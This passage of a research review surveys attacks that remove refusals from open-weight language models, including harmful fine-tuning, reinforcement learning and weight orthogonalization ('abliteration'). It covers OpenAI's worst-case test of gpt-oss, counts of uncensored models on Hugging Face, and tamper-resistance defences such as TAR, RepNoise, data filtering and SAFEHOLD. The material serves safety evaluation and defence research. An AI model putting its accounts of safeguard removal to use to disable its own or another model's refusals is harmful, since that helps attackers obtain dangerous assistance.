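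The unaltered model's score rose by 12.5 points between the two versions of the study, so the testing or scoring must have changed. The revised study accepts answers in more flexible formats, so stricter scoring may have contributed to the original 9.1%. The researchers may also have retrained the supervised model.

Liu and colleagues' figure is the average of GSM8K and two tests of sorting short texts into categories, so it could hide a loss in mathematics. But the three scores after the attack add up to 263.2, and the two sorting scores can't exceed 100 each, so the attacked Qwen must have scored at least 63% on GSM8K. That is incompatible with 9.1% but fits the revised 74.6%, so the two studies no longer clearly disagree about Qwen.

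HarmRLVR and Kabir and Tiganj's revised study still appear to disagree about Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 2.4% on GSM8K in the revised study, but averaged 67.4% over the three tests in HarmRLVR after the supervised attack. The related Llama 3 scored between 63% and 66% on one of the sorting tests in every version that Liu and colleagues tested. If Llama 3.1 did about as well on that test, its GSM8K score in HarmRLVR must have been at least 36%, even if it scored 100% on the remaining test.

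Both teams fine-tuned all of the weights on harmful answers to 64 requests, but Kabir and Tiganj used a learning rate ten times as high as Liu and colleagues did. It was also a hundred times as high as the rate they used for reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that this mismatch may explain part of the difference in damage. When they stopped supervised training early, the models complied less often than those trained with reinforcement learning, but the models lost more ability if training continued.

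Liu and colleagues provide evidence that the learning rate matters for reinforcement learning too, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve a model's abilities. When they raised the learning rate to the one used in their supervised attack, Llama 3's accuracy was 72.7% after a fairly short run, still above the supervised model's 66.1%. With longer training, both accuracy and the attack success rate fell to zero.

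The measured loss of ability also depends on the test. After Liu and colleagues' supervised attack, Llama 3's score fell from 81.3% to 51.6% on GSM8K, but only from 29.4% to 28.4% on a harder mathematics test. A general loss of mathematical ability should have lowered the second score more. The attacked model may instead have skipped steps or presented its GSM8K answers badly, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

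TamperBench supports the view that large losses are avoidable, since Hossain and colleagues found supervised attacks that made models highly harmful while keeping at least 90% of their original MMLU-Pro scores. They did not test Qwen2.5 or use mathematics to select the attacks, so this doesn't rule out losses like those in the table. Together, the studies show that supervised fine-tuning can severely damage a model's other abilities but doesn't have to. Kabir and Tiganj used one demanding form of it, so their results can't be used to estimate how much damage imitation does in general.

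### The missing comparison inside a reasoning model

Both of Kabir and Tiganj's models were instruction-tuned, so their findings about recognition, internal similarity and repair may not apply to reasoning models. HarmRLVR included two reasoning models but mainly examined their outputs. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% after either attack, while the distilled DeepSeek model's rose from 74.3% to about 83% after each. An attack on refusals is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues limited the length of its replies, so the original may have run out of space while reasoning, and the altered versions may have reached an answer sooner.

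Three other studies cover parts of the gap, but none compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and orthogonalization inside the same reasoning model. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed refusal directions from four reasoning models. Yong and Bach measured compliance and perceived harm in models trained to reason on harmless problems. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B at the end of the user's prompt and used it to study multiple-choice questions, but did not compare unaligned versions of the model.

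Such a comparison would need to examine activations before and after the chain of thought. An altered model might initially represent a request as harmful and then reason toward complying, or it might already have lost the tendency to refuse before it began reasoning. Researchers usually measure instruction-tuned models at the end of the user's prompt, but measuring only there could miss the first of these changes.

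## Developers' worst-case tests and altered models in circulation

Testing the version a developer plans to release may show that the model refuses to discuss biological weapons, but not how much it could help with them once someone removes its refusals. To find out, the developer can fine-tune its own model for harm and measure what the altered version can do before deciding whether to release the original. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning model. Few other developers seem to have done the same, although the public can now download thousands of models with their refusals removed.

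### How much refusals hide

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI published in July 2025, estimates a model's usable dangerous ability as

$$\text{effective ability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry or hacking that the model gets right. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in effective ability between the model without its safeguards and the original.

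In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while altered versions answered up to 95%. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time, their effective abilities (accuracy times compliance) would be 0.52 and 0.81. Nearly all the originals scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only those would have found the smallest and largest models about equally safe. The Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) showed the same pattern.

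The formula probably understates how fast the gap grows. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. After correcting for this, 55% accuracy corresponds to answering about 40% of the questions without guessing, and 85% corresponds to about 80%. By this estimate, dangerous knowledge doubles between the smallest and largest Llama models instead of growing by about half.

The formula also leaves out the quality of the altered models' writing. Fine-tuning typically lowered the ratings of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A fine-tuned model's score may therefore overstate its usefulness to a criminal. Weight orthogonalization had almost no effect on these ratings.

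All the models in the study were instruction-tuned. The accuracy test took each answer from the first token's probabilities, so a reasoning model would have had no chance to reason before answering. The gap could be wider for reasoning models, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI altered gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, both to remove refusals and to add to its abilities. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They tested biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from a worrying level and a little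 more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI began its worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as the GPQA science test. Microsoft's GRP-Obliteration later removed most refusals from the smaller gpt-oss-20b by training on a single prompt, so an attacker doesn't need a large budget for this step.

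Next, they trained the model to be more capable in each domain. For biology, it learned to alternate between reasoning and searching the web while working on specialist problems. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant exploits a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The model could run commands and browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

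Because they also tested the version that had only lost its refusals, the total gain can be split in two:

$$\text{final} - \text{released} = (\text{no refusals} - \text{released}) + (\text{final} - \text{no refusals})$$

The first part is ability that the refusals had hidden. The second is ability that came from the further training and tools.

On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fully trained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. The model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

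In cybersecurity, removing refusals added nothing, because the released model had never refused any of the test tasks. Further training in hacking added little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. On five simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early, which the hacking training did little to fix.

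### The comparison behind the release

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, its closed reasoning model, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals. The table summarises the biology results.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
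| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions about threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

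The unaltered gpt-oss also beat the other open-weight models at troubleshooting unpublished protocols, so this advantage did not depend on malicious training. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3 and only slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the original gpt-oss would add little risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it in August 2025.

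OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models that it had not fine-tuned for harm or given the same tools, though it used jailbreaks to get past their refusals. Similar training would probably have improved those models too, so the test may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do. Such an error would make a developer more cautious about publishing a model. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the cybersecurity examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

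Each release also changes the baseline against which the next is measured. If every new open-weight model scored three points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous knowledge, each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but ten releases would raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

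### How the result has aged

The cybersecurity finding describes models from mid-2025. Open-weight models have since improved greatly, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

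GLM-5.3, the next model in the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete cyberattack programs by itself. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in one test the model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The difference could be due to chance.

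GLM-5.3's refusals gave little protection even without fine-tuning. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Removing such a model's remaining refusals would add much less danger than it did for gpt-oss in biology, because an attacker can already use most of the model's ability.

### Whether other developers ran similar tests

Developers rarely ran worst-case tests in 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta reported assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks but gave no methods or results. DeepSeek later tested R1 without external filters, but did not remove the refusal behavior trained into the model's weights.

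Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, after which Z.ai published the weights under a permissive licence. Early access can reveal much about a model's abilities, but it is not the same as fine-tuning the model for harm and measuring the result.

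However, Z.ai had already trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, while OpenAI gave gpt-oss similar practice only as part of its worst-case test. The released GLM-5.3 may therefore be closer to the limit of what an attacker could get from it, at least in cybersecurity. We can't infer the same for biology, because practice at hacking doesn't show what a model could do there without its refusals.

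Microsoft described a broader check in a statement quoted in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Aaj TV's reprint of a Reuters story from January 2026. The company said it assesses risks before release, including those of models that people run on their own computers. These assessments could include tests of altered models, but Microsoft didn't specify that.

Government bodies also test open-weight models, often after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks after the model's release. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and that its results on safeguards and security were mixed. Assessments published after release can warn defenders, but they come too late to affect the developer's decision to publish the weights.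 No developer of a 2026 open-weight reasoning model appears to have published a study comparable to OpenAI's.

### Counting altered models

The main public source of altered models is Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, cites more than 6,000 models altered by weight orthogonalization (abliteration) alone, up from about 600 in 2024. New software has made the edit much easier, and it now takes little expertise and sometimes only a few minutes.

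These models make up a tiny part of the platform. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher's scan in November found 3,273,389 public model repositories, of which 6,500 would be about 0.2%. But the low share is little comfort, because anyone who wants to misuse an altered model needs only one that is capable.

Many of the altered models have probably never undergone harmful fine-tuning. Abliteration involves no training, and WYSU cites research by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, which found that abliterated models outnumber those altered by all other methods. If the labels are accurate, fine-tuned models are a minority. Their number can't be calculated by subtracting 6,000 from 6,500, because the two counts come from different months and may have used different searches. Casper and colleagues, however, write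 that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and Casper described about 7,000 search results in the same way in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*.

The share of reasoning models among the altered models in circulation is also unknown, because the published counts don't separate them from instruction-tuned models. Some are certainly present, since Wallace and colleagues cite altered versions of DeepSeek-R1 and of models distilled from it. To estimate the share, researchers would have to trace a random sample of uploads to their original models and check whether the altered versions still reason.

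The number of uploads is also an imperfect measure of how many working models exist. Several uploads may be copies of one model in different file formats, and models that people alter and keep private aren't counted. Uploaders choose the labels and often supply the only evidence that the alteration worked. One uploader claims that its version of GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, but a low refusal rate doesn't show that the answers are good. The November scan found two supposedly uncensored models that contained a hidden program for taking control of the user's computer.

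### Evidence of use and harm

Download figures come closer to measuring use. According to *Free software easily strips guardrails from Meta, Google's open AI models*, the developer of one removal tool says people have used it to make more than 3,500 models. These have been downloaded 13 million times in total, by the developer's account, or about 3,700 times per model on average. However, the developer has an interest in reporting a large number, and the total may include repeat downloads by the same user and models that were downloaded but never run.

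In the Reuters story that quoted Microsoft, Vicens reported that researchers had found thousands of servers running open-source language models outside the major platforms' security controls, and that safeguards were missing in hundreds of cases. This is better evidence that models are being used than an upload is, but it doesn't establish what the operators wanted or whether anyone was harmed.

Nobody can monitor these private copies, so evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. WYSU describes social media users who said they had generated pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended a removal tool to another who wanted to make scam calls. Samuel Hunter of NCITE was especially worried that the cheerful tone of some altered models could encourage an isolated person to carry out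 a plan.

None of these accounts shows how much the altered model contributed. The evidence of harm is clearer for image generators than for text models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Among text models, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims of a cyberattack often can't tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

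Closed models can also be misused. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, opens by reporting that someone had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support biological weapons work. Open-weight models raise the added concern, stated in the headline, that they are easier to manipulate and may have no one overseeing their use.

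### What the platform allows

Hugging Face's rules don't make clear whether people may share altered models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the rules as prohibiting content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A person who removes a model's refusals may have none of those purposes. The rules also allow the company to moderate models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that they don't define the criteria or process.

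In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that other models from the same uploader remained available, including another altered GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. Other people's models marketed for cyberattacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one model. The company had acknowledged in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that openness comes with less control over risk and that AI models are unusually hard to moderate.

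Taking down an upload makes a model harder to find but doesn't remove existing copies. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, pointed out that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between doing that and offering altered models to everyone. On this view, platform rules mainly affect people who lack the skill or patience to alter a model. That group is shrinking as the tools become easier to use.

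### Legitimate reasons to remove refusals

People also alter models for useful work. Security professionals need to examine flaws and write test attacks, which an ordinary model may refuse to do, and police may want to simulate a terrorist attack. Safety research also depends on altered models, as in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and o3, and Souly and colleagues' experiment with Dolphin.

The developer of a removal tool says that most of the demand comes from research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Stokel-Walker's article. No usage data confirm this, and the lack of monitoring hides legitimate work as well as misuse. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose team identified the refusal direction, favours a compromise that would let users customise models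 without removing nearly all of their safeguards.

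## Attempts to make refusals survive or to restore them

Developers can try to protect refusals before they release a model, during fine-tuning, or afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that protection during or after fine-tuning depends on a provider who controls the training. A company that sells fine-tuning has this control, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can skip both the protective step and the repair. Only a defence already built into the weights can work against them, and none of the built-in defences for refusals in TamperBench withstood a thorough search for a successful attack.

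### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, rehearsed attacks while the model was still in the developer's hands. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. The developer runs a short harmful fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model and measures how unsafe the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeats the procedure with other attacks. The quantity to minimise is

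$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is high if the model with weights θ is unsafe after an attack. The second is high if the model has become worse at harmless text or its activations on that text have drifted from their earlier values. The two λs set the balance between safety and ability.

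TAR computes the adjustment that would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original model. This avoids tracing the calculation back through the whole attack, which would be needed to work out exactly how each original weight affects the copy.

The choice of safety loss made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make harmful text as improbable as possible after the attack, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, which then quickly recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next token disrupted the attack throughout. They used this loss to suppress dangerous knowledge, and a form of preference optimization to protect refusals.

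The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The results after attack are averages over 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best other method, after attack | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
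| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the dangerous knowledge suppressed but lowered scores in other subjects by 8 to 13 points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues gave the refusal version far fewer rounds of training, which may explain part of the difference. It may also be easier to restore a general habit of complying than many separate facts.

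### Disrupting representations of harmful content

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's internal representations of harmful text largely intact. If so, an attacker only has to reconnect these representations to the model's output. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy them by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

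The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, so minimising it preserves the model's other abilities. The ascent term is the loss on harmful text, and it is subtracted, so training lowers the probability the model assigns to such text. The noise term measures how much the activations for harmful text differ from random noise.

The defence includes a noise term because a model can assign harmful text a low probability and still retain the information needed to write it, perhaps by changing only how its last layers turn activations into words. The term pushes the activations in every layer towards noise, which is meant to remove this information so that fine-tuning cannot recover it. A test described in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reasoning. Freezing the lower layers during the defence eliminated nearly all of the protection,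 while freezing the upper layers made almost no difference.

In the original experiments, Llama 2 7B was attacked with 10,000 harmful examples and its outputs were then scored for harmfulness by a classifier. The average score was 0.72 to 0.74 without a defence and 0.12 to 0.13 with RepNoise. Extra safety training gave no protection, and neither did RepNoise's ascent term without its noise term. However, the attack and the defence drew their examples from the same collection, which made the attack easier to defend against.

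One of the controls also casts doubt on the classifier. A network with random weights, and therefore no knowledge, scored between 0.82 and 0.86 after the same attacks. The classifier evidently gave high scores to text that sounded harmful, whether or not it contained any knowledge.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested RepNoise against their own five attacks and found an average attack success rate of 74.5%, slightly above the 72.5% for an ordinary Llama 3 model. The comparison is rough because the defended model was an older Llama 2, but they did not find the strong protection reported in the first study.

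### How the defences did in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues' main experiment included attacks on five hardened Llama models published by other researchers, one of which used TAR. They also applied seven built-in defences themselves to three models (Llama 3 8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-8B) and attacked the results with the same search and the same limit on lost ability.

Four of the seven defences made little difference, leaving the average StrongREJECT score within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the attacks still raised harmfulness to at least 0.70. A published version hardened with CRL was somewhat safer after training on harmless data (0.26 against 0.35 without the defence), but not after malicious attacks (0.85 with and without it).

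TAR did best, but the published TAR model's worst-case harmfulness score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the original. About 8 percentage points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A model this weak would also give less useful answers to harmful requests, so the lower harmfulness score may partly reflect lost ability. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average harmfulness score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models, including Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three that can reason at length.

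Some of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a short attack with mostly harmless data and tuned two defences against it. With Booster, Qwen3-8B's score after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, and the Llama base model's fell from 0.56 to 0.41. With a version of TAR, the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Every tuned model still scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack. Such defences might therefore limit accidents, or a customer who hides a few harmful examples in a large upload, but not someone who can train the model as they like.

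*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, found that defences of this kind also fail against changes that need no fine-tuning.

Defences often do worse in later tests than in first reports. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand several hundred.

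### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Removing a model's refusals poses less risk if the model never learned how to make a dangerous pathogen. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats. A program searched every document for terms from a list and let about 92% through. The strictest filter discarded the rest. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

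O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with harmless public multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. They also ran a stricter test in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored at about chance on that test, and they showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects.

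The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that, like RepNoise, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

This barrier is modest in absolute terms, because each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless texts and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

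However, filtering training data doesn't make refusals survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models whose developers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. If a model trained without information about biological weapons lost its refusals, it would try to help build one but would lack the knowledge to do it well. It would still be as useful as an unfiltered model for a scam that requires no special knowledge.

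### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later refined the filter by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in Rathi and Radford's experiments, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models.

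Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical texts from the training data of small models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At regular intervals they added a training step that lowered the probability the model assigned to some of the removed texts. RepNoise's ascent term uses the same idea, but it gave no lasting protection when Rosati and colleagues applied it without the noise term to a finished model.

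The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. "Unlearning afterwards" means filtering followed by a standard method for suppressing knowledge in a finished model.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Unlearning afterwards | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
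| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the required training about 20-fold compared with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models of most concern are far larger. Suppression also caused a slight loss in general knowledge and a larger one in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

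However, the absolute numbers are tiny. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 2.09 million tokens is roughly 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Filtering alone also appears much weaker in their results than in those of O'Brien and colleagues. The two studies measured different things, and a model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary before it can answer questions about it. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

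### Whether a model could look up or rebuild what is missing

A filtered model can use dangerous information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on this "open-book" test. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

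O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could read the same abstract without the model, so the model adds less when the information is easy to find. It may add more when the information is scattered or hard to understand. Access to a browser was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved in biology, which suggests that looking things up matters for a capable reasoning model. But gpt-oss started with much more ability than the filtered models, and the open-book test involved no searching.

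There is less evidence on whether a model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made models unlearn well-known algorithms and then asked them to solve problems that required them. Without hints, the models failed to recover nearly half of the algorithms. Feedback from a program that checked their attempts kept them reasoning and raised the success rate, but didn't let them recover any more algorithms.

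Unlearning can leave traces, so some of the apparent reinventions may have been memories. A model can check an algorithm by reasoning alone, but much of biology depends on facts that someone had to discover in a laboratory, and those should be harder to rebuild. These points support a guess but don't test it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had no instruction tuning, and neither they nor Glarou and Jaggi trained a filtered model to reason at length and then checked whether the missing knowledge came back.

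### Protecting refusals while a customer fine-tunes

A company that runs the training can mix its own safety lessons into a customer's data. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, describe a method of this kind called SAFEHOLD, which they built for models that write code. The provider chooses eight harmful requests and one standard refusal in advance. At every training step, the model minimises

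$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the customer's examples. The second keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to each of the eight requests close to the original model's. The third trains the model to complete the whole refusal.

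Tian and colleagues included the third term because a refusal opening did not guarantee a full refusal. After fine-tuning on harmful code, one model gave refusal openings a probability between 60% and 90% for 68 test requests. In 52 of them, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. Qi and colleagues had found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and this result shows that protecting only those tokens is not enough.

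SAFEHOLD was much more effective than either of its parts alone. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on requests for malicious code. The average attack success rate was 95.1% without a defence and 23.1% with SAFEHOLD. It was 71.9% when they protected only the first token's probabilities and 43.3% when they used only the full refusals. The best of five competing defences reduced it to 47.4%. The original models had complied with 52.0% of the requests, so models protected by SAFEHOLD complied less often than they had before the harmful fine-tuning.

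Other figures in the study are harder to accept. After training on compliant answers, the undefended models complied with nearly all harmful requests but fully refused 59.0% of harmless ones, compared with 4.3% for the original models. Such training should make refusals of harmless requests rarer. Either the training damaged the models in some unusual way or the grader misread their replies, and both would make SAFEHOLD's rate of 2.7% look better by comparison.

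Tian and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests from a model's activations. In the later layers, these classifiers were almost perfectly accurate even after fine-tuning had made three models comply with more than 96% of harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj found that supervised fine-tuning badly damaged the models' own ratings of harm. The two findings are compatible because a new classifier can find information that the model no longer uses. The classifier may also pick up differences in topic that have little to do with recognising harm.

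Tian and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and the method would need changes to work on them. The provider would have to decide whether to protect the start of the chain of thought, the start of the answer, or both. The eight lessons would probably also need to include safety reasoning so that they don't teach the model to skip its chain of thought, as in Yong and Bach's remedy for models trained on harmless problems.

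### Repairing orthogonalized models

Halloran tested whether training on instruction data could restore refusals in the six models after weight orthogonalization. The data contained about 243,000 general instructions with good answers and was not designed to teach safety. All six models refused more often after this training. Halloran reports that the instruction-tuned models recovered between 40.5% and 69.8% of their refusal "guardrails", which could mean a share of the refusals they had lost or of their original refusal rate.

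This seems to contradict the finding that harmless instruction data weakens refusals. Training on such data may move a model towards the level of caution in the data's answers, which would lower the refusal rate of a cautious model and raise that of a model that refuses very little. Orthogonalized models may also be easy to repair because the edit removes so little. Kabir and Tiganj restored refusals in them just by putting back the missing direction, and new training can let a model write along that direction again. Halloran did not train the unaltered models on the same data, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

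The repaired models were also worse at writing jailbreaks against other models, but it is unclear by how much. Halloran reports an average reduction in the success rate of 37.5% in the introduction and 45.3% in the results section. The results appear only in charts, so readers can't recalculate the average. The 45.3% may be a copying error, because Halloran reports the same figure for the average loss of refusals in jailbreak-tuned reasoning models. It is safest to assume that the success rate fell by somewhat more than a third. Help with cyberattacks changed less consistently, decreasing in three models and increasing in the other three.

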